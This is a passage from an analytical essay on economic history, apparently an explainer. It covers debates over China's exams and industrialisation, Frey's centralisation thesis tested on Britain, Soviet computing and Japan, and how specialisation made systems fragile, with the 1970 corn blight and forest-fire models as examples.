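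#### Did the exams narrow people's ideas?

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, thinks the exams did harm much earlier. He distinguishes "scale", the capacity to do the same thing across a large country, from "scope", the variety of its ideas and institutions. The exams gave emperors scale by training ambitious men in one body of thought, but this reduced scope. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey includes a similar trade-off in a general theory of centralisation.

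Huang uses a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2023), an account of one of his lectures. His index divides the number of inventions in each dynasty by its population in millions, as Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* explains. The index peaks between 220 and 580, when China was split into rival kingdoms. Huang dates the start of the decline to the late sixth century, about when the Sui dynasty reunified the country and made the exams a regular system. *Reframing the Needham Question* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2025) contrasts this with the usual date, the sixteenth or seventeenth century.

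Song China challenges Huang's thesis because it was unified, used the civil service exams and was still highly inventive. Huang acknowledges this in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, but says the earlier period still ranks first for inventiveness when he gives more weight to important inventions.

Dividing inventions by population creates another problem. China had 32 million people in 961 and 121 million in 1109, by Chao's figures, so inventions would have had to almost quadruple to keep the index from falling. But one good plough design can serve any number of farmers, so technology could have advanced faster under the Song even while inventions per person fell. Population counts from a time of war and division are also likely to miss many people, which would inflate the index for Huang's best period.

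Other countries offer a rough check on Huang's theory. Korea used a similar exam from 958 to 1894 and Vietnam from 1075 to 1919, while Japan used one only between the eighth and twelfth centuries. Japan industrialised before the others, as the theory would suggest. But Broadberry and Zhai find that Japan overtook the Yangzi Delta only after 1868, about seven centuries after its exams had lapsed. The exams also encouraged literacy, which Huang himself credits with helping East Asian industry in the twentieth century.

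### Coal, wages and rival states

Pomeranz attributes Britain's lead mainly to resources. In his account, the Yangzi Delta and northwest Europe both faced a shortage of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain had coal near its centres of industry, and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have taken up vast areas of European land. China's main coalfields were in the north, far from the Delta.

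The argument fits a divergence that began around 1800 better than one that began around 1700. British productivity was already growing by 0.49% a year between the 1640s and the 1690s, before steam power. Overseas trade may still have helped then, since the capacity of Britain's merchant fleet grew fivefold between 1570 and 1670. Coal better explains why growth continued than why it began.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so an inventor there could profit from even a crude machine that burned fuel to save labour. The same machine would lose money where wages were low and fuel was expensive. Dutch wages were also high, but the Netherlands lacked Britain's cheap coal, and its productivity fell during the eighteenth century. Allen's account does not depend on any difference in talent or culture between Europe and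 China.

Joel Mokyr gives more weight to ideas. Europe had many competing states but a shared community of scholars, so a thinker whose work offended one ruler could find readers or protection under another. Mokyr calls this a market for ideas. China had one court, which could do more to suppress an unwelcome idea. The historian Wen-yuan Qian made a related argument in 1985, and Lin's reply to Qian also applies to Mokyr. The philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) challenged the official doctrine. The Ming court banned his teaching three times, but his followers spread it through hundreds of private academies.

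Political division alone cannot be enough to produce long-term growth. Italy, Spain and Germany were also part of divided Europe, yet Broadberry and Zhai find no long-term growth in income per person outside northwest Europe between 1300 and 1800. Mokyr's fuller account includes contact between scientists and skilled craftsmen, and England does look unusual in this respect. In the eighteenth century, 9–12% of its teenage boys started an apprenticeship that required a fee.

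### A trap or too little reward?

Elvin's trap is not necessarily lock-in in the sense used for keyboards and railways. When labour costs 0.4 coins a day, each buyer of the invented machine loses 20 coins, even if a thousand people buy it together, so they have no coordination problem to solve. But if making many machines would cut the price to 60 coins, everyone could gain 20 and yet nobody would want to buy first, much as in Arthur's example of the technology that starts badly and improves quickly. Allen's theory allows for this too, because high British wages could make early machines worth buying until they were good enough to sell elsewhere.

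If a society stagnates only because it lacks incentives, it should respond when wages and resources change. China did so in the seventeenth century. War during the change from Ming to Qing killed about a quarter of the population, which left the survivors with more land, and income and productivity rose. Broadberry and Zhai compare this with Britain after the Black Death, when scarce labour encouraged people to build water-powered mills for finishing cloth. New territory and government loans for tools and livestock also helped China. Its gains faded as the population recovered, whereas Britain largely kept its own. This favours incentives over lock-in as the explanation for stagnation in farming, although it doesn't explain why the two countries later diverged.

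The spread of modern factories in China supports the same reading. According to a study that Lin cites, by the early twentieth century Chinese-owned modern factories outnumbered foreign-owned ones by more than ten to one. Contact with the West had made new machines available, and individual owners could profit from them without waiting for the rest of the country to switch.

Regional evidence is more favorable to explanations based on national institutions. The Delta was about 75% richer than China as a whole in the 1820s, yet its productivity fell, rose and fell again in the same periods as the national figure. If productivity depended only on local wages and land, the Delta might have followed a different course. Part of the resemblance comes from the method, since Broadberry and Zhai use the same national series of book titles for both estimates.

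The exams are the strongest candidate for lock-in. A family that taught its son mathematics instead of the classics gave up his best chance of a career, even if more mathematicians would have helped the country. An emperor could have changed the syllabus, but the exam system helped keep him in power. Huang and Clair Yang found that candidates from wealthy families did worse in the final round, where the emperor presided and knew their backgrounds. They think emperors wanted officials without an independent power base. This resembles MacAskill's persistent path-dependence, in which the people in power could change course but choose not to.

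Even so, a narrow education does not explain why productivity fell under the Qing, because people who stop inventing normally keep the methods they have. Broadberry and Zhai point to grain markets that became less connected, a workforce that stayed in farming, and growing pressure on land.

It is also unclear whether China could have industrialised in 1400 or 1700. *Why the Industrial Revolution didn't happen in China* (Swanson, 2016) reports Mokyr's view that industrialisation was not inevitable even in Europe. If he is right, most societies would have failed to industrialise on their own, and no special trap is needed to explain why China did too.

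## Why did Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan lose ground?

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey applies his theory of centralisation to modern economies as well as imperial China. He argues that the institutions that help a country grow in one period can hold it back in the next, and the Soviet Union and Japan are two of his main examples. Britain after 1870 is a useful comparison because it also lost ground to its rivals, although it had little central coordination.

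### Frey's thesis

A country that is behind can copy technology that already works elsewhere. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that central bureaucracies do this well because officials know what to build and can judge each factory against a known standard. A country at the frontier has nobody to copy, so its people must try many ideas without knowing which will work. Frey thinks independent firms and inventors are better at this. *Freedom and the Future*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his summary: "Innovation demands breaking rules, but efficient execution relies on following them."

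For example, if ten firms each try a different design with a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. A ministry that puts all the money into one design might double that design's chance of success, but only to 20%. Once everyone knows which design works, though, spending on the other nine wastes money.

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti published a formal model of a similar idea in 2006. A simplified version with invented figures shows how an early strength can become a weakness. Suppose technology at the frontier improves by 2% a year. A coordinated country adds 1% a year through its own inventions, plus 3% of its gap with the frontier through copying. A decentralised country adds 2% through its own inventions, but only 1% of its gap through copying. The table shows how fast each country's technology grows at different distances from the frontier.

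| Level compared with the frontier | Coordinated country | Decentralised country |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 67% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The coordinated country should change its institutions when it reaches two-thirds of the frontier level. If it doesn't, it stops catching up at 75% of the frontier. It still grows as fast as the frontier, so it has not stagnated in absolute terms. In the 2006 model, firms that profit from the old policies may bribe politicians to keep them.

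### Britain's early start

Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Over the same period, the American share rose from 15% to 32% and the German share from 9% to 15%. British output kept growing, and in 1913 the average Briton was still richer than the average German.

Veblen, who mocked Britain's small coal wagons, thought the country was at a disadvantage because it had industrialised first. Germany could adopt British methods without the old equipment and habits that had developed around them.

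Old equipment is not necessarily a handicap. Suppose an old British mill produces cloth for £10 a bale, while a new mill costs £5 a bale to build and £6 a bale to run. A German firm starting from nothing pays £11 a bale in total. The British owner is right to keep the old mill, even though the German one looks more advanced. If the total cost of a new mill later falls to £9 a bale, the British owner can build one as cheaply as anybody else.

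In 1955 the economist Marvin Frankel argued that technical interrelatedness made replacement harder as an industry matured, because a new machine might also need a new building or different transport. This alone does not put an early starter at a disadvantage, since a newcomer has to pay for the whole system too. The economist Charles Kindleberger pointed out that the parts often had different owners, as Scott found with the coal wagons. The argument that an early start carries a penalty is therefore most convincing where ownership was divided.

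#### Did Victorian managers fail?

Other historians blamed complacent businessmen. *From damnation to redemption* (McCloskey and Sandberg, 1971) reviews this debate. McCloskey and Lars Sandberg were among the economists who tested the charge by calculating how much profit British firms lost by not adopting a foreign method. If the loss was close to zero, the managers had chosen sensibly given their costs.

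In 1913 about four-fifths of British cotton spindles were still on mules, while American mills mostly used ring frames. Sandberg calculated that mules remained profitable for fine yarn, because Britain had plenty of skilled mule spinners and mules could use cheaper cotton. McCloskey found that British steelmakers were about as productive as American ones. But Peter Lindert and Keith Trace found that British soda makers lost money by keeping the Leblanc process long after the cheaper Solvay process became available.

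Mokyr's *Entrepreneurship and the Industrial Revolution in Britain* (2008) credits economists of this school with debunking the idea that socially caused "entrepreneurial failure" explains the late Victorian decline. But a manager can choose well within an arrangement that serves the country badly. William Lazonick replied to Sandberg that ring-spun yarn was expensive to move because mills shipped it on heavy wooden bobbins. British spinning and weaving firms were usually separate, so they had to pay for this shipping. A company that did both could have avoided much of the expense, but a spinner could not reorganise the industry alone. As with Van Vleck and Scott on coal wagons, whether British firms chose well depends on whether the alternative includes a change of ownership.

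Britain does not fit a simple version of Frey's thesis, in which central control causes decline. It had many small family firms, while Germany had cartels and large banks that worked closely with industry. If coordination mattered, Britain probably had too little of it. Frey's full theory allows for this because, as FEPS's *No guide for the future* explains, he thinks a country can fall behind by favouring either experiment or size for too long. Waber, in *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, objects that Frey credits cartels with Germany's fast growth in the nineteenth century but blames them for slow growth in the United States. Frey could reply that cartels have different effects at different distances from the frontier, although both countries were catching up with Britain for most of that century.

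### Soviet computers

Soviet engineers began with their own designs. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working electronic computer by 1950, one of the first in continental Europe. In 1958 a group at Moscow State University built Setun, which used base three instead of base two. Lebedev's BESM-6 of the late 1960s could do about a million operations a second.

These machines could not easily share programs. The BESM-6 stored a character in six bits, while the Minsk-32 used seven. In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same software. Two years later, Soviet planners called for a compatible family of their own, known as Ryad ("row").

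#### The decision to copy IBM

V.K. Levin, who ran the pilot project for Ryad, defends the choice of System/360 in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He recalls that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write a full set of system software. Copying IBM's design would let Soviet users run IBM's programs. IBM also published detailed manuals for customers around the world, and Soviet bookshops already sold some in translation.

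The Soviet government considered French, British and German partners before settling on IBM's design at the end of 1969. Levin blames the failure of the British and German talks on a shortage of foreign currency and on political conflicts. The decision may have started earlier than the official history records. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a senior official had leaked a plan to follow System/360 about ten years earlier.

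Levin had a stake in the project, and other accounts are less favourable. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists. Kuzminskiy (2023) reports that Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who led the official commission on the project, opposed copying IBM in late 1969. The copies were also slower at first than the BESM-6. The largest model in the first series, released in 1978, did 700,000 operations a second. However, planners did not intend it mainly for scientific calculations, which were the BESM-6's strength.

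#### What copying achieved

In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA judged that copying IBM's designs removed many of the risks of developing a new series and sometimes saved labour and time. Copying also committed the Soviet bloc to staying compatible with IBM. The Soviet lag was about seven years in the mid-1970s, and the agency expected it to grow. It forecast that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s.

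The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when equivalent products first became available in each country:

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes copied from IBM | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

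The Soviet lag in mainframes was about the same for the first and second Ryad series, so by this measure the copies had not fallen further behind. The CIA estimated that the lag was about four years longer for ordinary users, because Soviet production was smaller and of lower quality.

A country that stays a fixed number of years behind the leader has worse technology, but its technology improves at the same rate. If computers improve by 20% a year, a country seven years behind has machines 3.6 times worse than the leader's. The Soviet Union gave up the chance to lead in mainframes, but copying did not stop its computers from improving.

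The Soviet Union's more original designs did no better. Lebedev's old institute in Moscow developed the Elbrus-1, which shared some features with an American computer but had a more ambitious structure with up to ten processors. Most of the machines it delivered seem to have had only one processor. The CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, while the American Cray-1 had been available since 1976. Supercomputers are harder to build than ordinary mainframes, so this does not show that copying was the better policy, but it makes it hard to blame the delay on the decision to copy.

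The lag had also begun earlier. According to Bodrova and Kalinov, Soviet leaders acknowledged in 1967 that earlier efforts had failed and that the gap was still growing. IBM's own customers were locked in to the System/360 design too, because changing it would have meant rewriting their programs. IBM kept improving its computers anyway, so the design cannot explain why one country moved faster than the other.

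#### Factories and targets

Production was a more serious problem than design. The Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for making plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant type of computer memory. The Japanese company handed over the factory in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to low-quality Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

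Low output then made it harder for Soviet chipmakers to improve. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American makers said that high volumes helped them find production faults quickly. Soviet factories had fewer opportunities to learn this way. Such learning is the same kind of increasing return that Arthur described for aircraft.

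Planning targets discouraged Soviet managers from experimenting. Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a month and its manager earns a bonus for making 1,200 a year. Installing better equipment stops production for two months and then raises output by 10%. The factory makes only 1,100 machines that year, so the manager loses the bonus. It could make 1,320 the next year, but planners can raise the target to match. The country gains from the equipment, but the manager takes the risk without any reward. The CIA attributed the Soviet lag partly to weak incentives for innovation and to secrecy that kept engineers from learning about one another's work.

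This evidence supports Frey's view that Soviet institutions were bad at experimenting. He contrasts Zelenograd, an electronics centre near Moscow that officials controlled, with Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between start-ups trying different ideas. But Frey also expects central planning to be good at work that needs reliable manufacturing more than new ideas, and Soviet factories struggled with that kind of work too, including making plated-wire memory and copies of existing mainframes.

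#### Other causes of the Soviet slowdown

By common Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s. Allen attributes much of this to the end of surplus farm labour, the cost of extracting resources in Siberia, and heavy spending on modernising old factories. The armed forces also took many of the best researchers. Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers, and Time reported that the American administration had blocked the sale of a $13 million machine.

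The timing makes it hard to argue that the Soviet Union failed mainly because it could not adapt to computers. Its growth began slowing before personal computers existed, so a lack of better computers cannot explain why the slowdown began. Better computers might have helped Soviet industry, but even in the United States, productivity growth did not clearly speed up until about 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

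The earlier Soviet boom may also have been smaller than reported. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Misread Soviet Economy* (1990) reports that the CIA overestimated Soviet economic performance for decades. In the early 1960s, the agency said the Soviet economy was half the size of America's and growing more than twice as fast. The Claremont Review of Books dismisses much of the post-war growth as spurious because the output did not meet people's needs. If early planning was less successful than Frey believes, the reversal he is trying to explain was smaller.

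### Japan's better factories

Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, according to Frey. Japanese manufacturers often owned shares in their suppliers, which American antitrust law discouraged, and worked closely with them on design and delivery.

Much of Japan's research went into making existing products cheaper and more reliable. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that Japanese firms spent about two-thirds of their research budgets on production processes and one-third on products, while American firms did roughly the reverse. This helped Japanese firms take products such as colour televisions and video recorders from the laboratory to a mass market.

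Frey argues that the same close ties became a disadvantage when software grew more important. Start-ups such as Apple and Microsoft could try new products, while Japan's large business groups, the keiretsu, left less room for newcomers. The government's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build a new kind of computer for AI, did not change this.

Ashish Arora, Lee Branstetter and Matej Drev found good evidence for part of this argument. They studied American patents and company records from the 1980s and 1990s and found that Japanese technology firms fell furthest behind in fields that depended heavily on software. Their results also suggest a simpler cause than Frey's, which is that Japan may have had too few trained software engineers. Such a shortage could have held back even a very competitive industry.

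#### The crash and the ageing population

Japanese share prices fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and land prices fell for much longer. Banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found that industries with many of these "zombie" firms created fewer jobs and had slower productivity growth. New firms struggled to enter, as Frey would expect, but the immediate cause was a banking crisis.

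Japan's working-age population (ages 15 to 64) also shrank after peaking in 1995. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult grew by about 32% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, compared with about 30% in the United States. This is strong evidence against the idea that Japan's technology stagnated while America's advanced rapidly during those two decades. The comparison doesn't cover how much Japan lost in the early 1990s.

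Catching up had also made further growth harder. Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four-fifths in 1990. Japan's growth would probably have slowed whatever its institutions, because there was less left to copy.

Japan remained strong in fields that reward careful refinement, which fits Frey's description of what Japanese firms do well. It was the world's largest producer of machine tools from 1982 to 2008, and its companies still make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits on computer chips. Chipmakers everywhere depend on Japanese materials, so refinement can remain valuable even at the frontier of technology.

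The decline of Japan's chip industry fits his theory less well. Japanese firms had about half the world market in the late 1980s but about a tenth by 2019. They lost much of the market for memory chips to South Korea's Samsung, part of a family-controlled conglomerate that had grown with state support. Coordination alone therefore does not explain why Japan lost that market.

### How American antitrust cases opened markets

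The United States did more to limit its largest technology companies. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969. That June, IBM announced that it would start charging for most software separately from its computers. Independent programmers had found it hard to compete with software that seemed free, and now they could sell their own to IBM's customers. Frey credits antitrust policy with forcing this change. The lawsuit probably influenced IBM, but no court ordered the change, and the government dropped the case in 1982.

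The telephone company AT&T is a clearer example. A 1956 settlement required it to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led other firms to invent more, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T could still keep rivals out of the telephone equipment market, so access to its patents was not enough there. The government broke up the company in 1984, about a decade before the commercial internet took off. Frey argues that without a single gatekeeper, internet companies were free to experiment.

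Jewell, in *Book Review*, replies that AT&T's Bell Labs was highly inventive because AT&T, as a regulated monopoly, could pay for long-term research. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947. He adds that state telephone monopolies in Europe and Asia helped develop digital exchanges and mobile phones. Even System/360, which the Soviet Union copied, came from a dominant company that staked billions of dollars on a single plan.

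Jewell's examples show that a large organisation can produce new technology, but not that it will let others use it freely. After the 1956 settlement, other firms could build on inventions that Bell Labs had made under a monopoly, and these firms made many of the later improvements. A country may therefore benefit from having both a well-funded central laboratory and rules that stop its owner from controlling how others develop its inventions.

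### State-backed successes

Governments have often supported research at the frontier. The American military paid for the computer network from which the internet developed and was an early buyer of microchips. The Taiwanese government provided nearly half the founding capital of TSMC, which became the leading manufacturer of advanced chips. In these cases, governments provided money without controlling every decision. Even the Soviet state had rival design bureaus for fighter aircraft, one of its stronger industries. Frey's argument is therefore much stronger against central control of decisions than against central funding.

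China's rise shows the same difference. Asian Century Institute's *Technology, innovation and the fate of nations* reports Frey's view that Beijing did not plan most of China's catch-up. Provinces and counties competed by trying different policies, while the central government rewarded successful officials. National industrial policy took off only around 2006. Urban private employment grew from 11 million in 1992 to 79 million in 2007, according to figures from Frey's book cited in the Claremont Review of Books.

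Frey thinks China has since become too centralised. Licences, loans and contracts increasingly favour companies with political connections, and officials encourage large numbers of low-value patents to meet targets. He accepts that private firms such as the AI company DeepSeek are still innovative, but says they have little legal protection if political priorities change.

So far, China's record is mixed evidence for this warning. Under tighter political control, the country became the largest maker of electric cars, batteries and solar panels. It made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Frey could reasonably answer that private companies such as BYD did much of this while competing fiercely. But that answer makes his theory harder to test, because no result could count against it if he treats China as centralised when it struggles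 and decentralised when it succeeds.

### How much can three countries prove?

Historians study Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan partly because they lost ground, so the three are not a random sample. A fair test would also include coordinated countries that kept up, such as Taiwan and South Korea, and decentralised countries that fell behind. Each of the three also had several other problems at the same time. With three cases and more than three possible causes, nobody can separate the effects statistically.

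Countries that grow much faster than average usually slow down, even without lock-in. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that a country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next. If the correlation between decades is 0.3 and growth rates vary as much in both, a country that grows 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade has an expected lead of only 1.5 points in the next. Someone looking for the cause of such a slowdown could blame whatever institutions the country had, even if they had done no harm.

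FEPS makes the related objection that Frey gives no clear way to tell when a country should switch approaches. Without one, people can identify the right moment only after growth has fallen. The simplified model above gives an exact switching point only because the copying and invention rates were known from the start.

Evidence from more countries offers some support for the thesis. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti compared developing countries with high and low barriers to starting a business. Those with high barriers did relatively well while far from the frontier, but their growth fell more sharply as they came closer. This is only a correlation, and barriers to new firms are one part of what Frey means by centralisation. A stronger test would classify each country's institutions before looking at its later growth, so that its success or failure could not influence the classification.

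## Why can specialisation make a system fragile?

The countries in Frey's account lost ground over decades, but a specialised system can also fail within a single season, as American corn growers found in 1970. Specialisation means concentrating on a few products, designs or methods and becoming very good at them. It can make a system fragile because its parts share a weakness, because its designers tailored it to the shocks they expected, or because its members have lost the ability to do anything else. These problems often occur together but have different remedies. For example, planting more varieties protects against a shared disease but does not help a company that has lost the ability to learn.

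### Shared weakness

Suppose ten farms have harvests that vary from year to year, each with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). If the harvests vary independently, good results on some farms offset bad ones on others, and the average harvest has a variance of only σ²/10. For *N* farms whose harvests have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

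The formula is the sum of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of farms, divided by *N*². This simplifies to ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*. Adding farms shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

| Correlation between farms | Variance with 10 farms | Variance with 1,000 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 0.001σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.28σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 0.50σ² |
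| 0.9 | 0.91σ² | 0.90σ² |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten farms are barely safer than one, and another 990 make almost no difference.

Correlated failure makes a total loss more likely without changing the average loss. If each of ten farms has a 5% chance of losing its crop in any year, they lose 5% of their crops on average, whether or not their failures are correlated. But all ten fail together about once in ten trillion years if the failures are independent, and once in twenty years if the farms all depend on one variety with one weakness. The difference matters most to people who must feed a country or insure its farmers.

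Past harvest figures don't show a weakness that no disease has yet exploited, so farms can appear to have almost independent risks until a disease makes them fail together.

### The 1970 corn blight

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. To stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, they once paid workers to pull off the tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many instead used plants that produce no usable pollen because they have Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85–90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 contained the Texas type.

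The crop still looked varied. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that Art Hooker, a University of Illinois scientist, warned in spring 1970 that breeders used many inbred lines but almost uniform cytoplasm. Differences in the plants' other genes offered little protection against a disease to which their shared cytoplasm made them vulnerable.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States until a new strain called race T attacked corn with Texas cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that the strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. Between late February and late August 1970, it spread from the southeastern states to Minnesota and Ontario. The July forecast was 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, about 14% less, and some fields lost nearly their whole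 crop.

Drought caused part of the shortfall. Darrel Good, a specialist in corn yields, said in *Blight is right* (2012) that he was fairly sure blight explained the decline, but that its effect was hard to separate from the weather's. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16% of the crop, or $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's figure of 25% is probably too high, since it is well above the whole shortfall from the forecast.

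The epidemic lasted only one year, partly through luck. In 1971 farmers in most regions planted 5–20% more resistant seed than expected, especially where blight had been worst, but many still planted susceptible seed. Bauer considers the weather more important. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the fungus. Yields were the highest on record, although about 55% of the monitored acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infection.

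Seed companies used this time to replace the susceptible seed. They could because corn with normal cytoplasm still existed and workers could remove tassels by hand. The new hybrids performed worse than the old ones, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, but they resisted the disease. The plant pathologist Jerald Pataky reports that the solution was in place two years after the epidemic, following one cycle of seed production, and that average yield was then 10% higher than ever before.

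*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* presents the epidemic as bad luck following a useful advance, not a grievous error by breeders, while Bruns blames over-reliance on Texas cytoplasm. The two views are compatible, because it was reasonable for seed companies to adopt the cytoplasm when they did not know about its weakness. Letting it spread to nearly nine-tenths of the crop was a separate risk, though no single company chose that share.

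### When is a monoculture worth having?

A farmer who plants a popular crop variety gives its parasites slightly more to feed on, and other farms bear almost all of the added risk. *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy* (Weitzman, 2000) models how much profit society should give up to reduce this risk.

In the model, each dangerous strain of parasite has a small probability ε of destroying any field. A variety that covers *B* fields eventually attracts *kB*^*z* strains. Ecologists have found a similar relationship between an island's size and its number of species, with *z* usually between 0.24 and 0.34. If *z* is 0.3, doubling the area of a crop increases the number of strains by about 23%.

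The variety dies out only if every field fails, which has a probability of [1 − (1 − ε)^(*kB*^*z*)]^*B*. It is at risk when it is rare, because few fields have to fail, and again when it becomes so common that it attracts a great many strains. There can be a wide safe range between these extremes.

The model does not show how close any real crop is to the upper danger point. Suppose ε is 1% and *z* is 0.3. If *k* is 1, so that a single field attracts one dangerous strain, extinction becomes more likely than not at about 260 billion fields. That threshold falls to 30 million fields if *k* is 10, and to about 550 if *k* is 100. Weitzman expects the problem to appear as a gradual rise in spending on crop protection, not as a sudden loss of the food supply.

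He then derives the best mix of varieties when ε is very small. Each variety's share is proportional to *e*^(*t*/λ), where *t* is the profit from growing one more unit of it and λ is the weight society gives to avoiding crop failure. The table shows the shares for three varieties with invented profits of 10, 8 and 5.

| Weight on security (λ) | Profit of 10 | Profit of 8 | Profit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
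| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 41% | 34% | 25% |

A near-monoculture is therefore worthwhile when its profit advantage is large compared with λ. Abandoning the other varieties entirely makes sense only if society gives no weight to security. Even an unprofitable variety is worth keeping in a small share, because a few surviving fields or viable stored seed would let farmers rebuild if the main crops failed.

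Weitzman assumes that fields and varieties fail independently, but admits that a disease that kills one strain is more likely to kill its close relatives. He expects the broad conclusion to hold anyway. The corn blight shows that relatedness still matters in practice, because someone who counted each hybrid in 1970 as a separate variety would have thought the crop much safer than it was.

### Tuning to expected shocks

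A system whose parts differ can also be fragile. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, study systems that were designed, or shaped by natural selection, to perform very well despite a known hazard. The same process makes these systems very sensitive to design flaws and to other kinds of hazard.

Their main example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each with a tree or nothing. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. The yield is the average share of sites that still have trees afterwards. When trees grow at random, adding more raises the yield until about 59% of the sites are full. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy nearly all of them.

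Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most. This produced yields above 0.9. Lines of empty sites acted as firebreaks between patches of trees, which were small where sparks were common and large where sparks were rare.

The design is vulnerable to small mistakes, because a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire cross it. It also depends on sparks falling in the pattern it was planned for. If they fall evenly instead, large fires become more common than small ones.

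A simpler example, with invented figures, shows the harm of planning for the wrong pattern. A forest has two halves of 100 hectares each, and the forester can build enough firebreaks to divide it into 12 patches. Each fire burns one patch. If 90% of fires start in the east, the best plan is nine patches there and three in the west.

| Plan | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the east | Average loss if 90% start in the west |
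|---|---|---|
| 9 patches east, 3 west | 13.3 hectares | 31.1 hectares |
| 6 patches in each half | 16.7 hectares | 16.7 hectares |

The specialised plan is better as long as more than three-quarters of fires start in the east. Its patch sizes vary more than those of the even plan, so its fragility doesn't come from a lack of variety. The forester could reduce the danger by accepting a lower expected yield. Carlson and Doyle point out that engineers often make this kind of trade-off.

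Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, including forests. They also claim that optimisation produces a power law, a pattern in which very large failures are much more common than a bell curve would predict, but this is disputed. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general version of the model yields this pattern only because Carlson and Doyle assume three other power laws. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* gives an exact solution that explains how the pattern arises in the forest model. The objection weakens the theory as a general account of disaster statistics, but it does not change the damage that misplaced firebreaks cause in the model.

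American breeders introduced a gene that protected oats against crown rust, a common disease, and farmers planted the resistant varieties widely. In the 1940s, another fungus caused an epidemic called Victoria blight in plants with that gene. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares this epidemic with the corn blight because in both cases breeders had introduced the vulnerable trait less than 30 years earlier. The oats also shared a weakness, but theirs came from the gene that protected them against crown rust.

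The first Ariane 5 rocket also failed for both reasons in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and could not handle the new rocket's higher sideways speed. The backup computer ran the same software, so it failed too. Using different software on the backup or testing the old software against the new flight path might have saved the rocket.

### Losing the ability to change

Organisations can become fragile by practising what they do well. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, define a competency trap as a situation in which an organisation gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and never gains enough experience with a better one to make the better one worth using. Arthur's increasing returns can therefore occur inside a single organisation, without any need to coordinate with other users.

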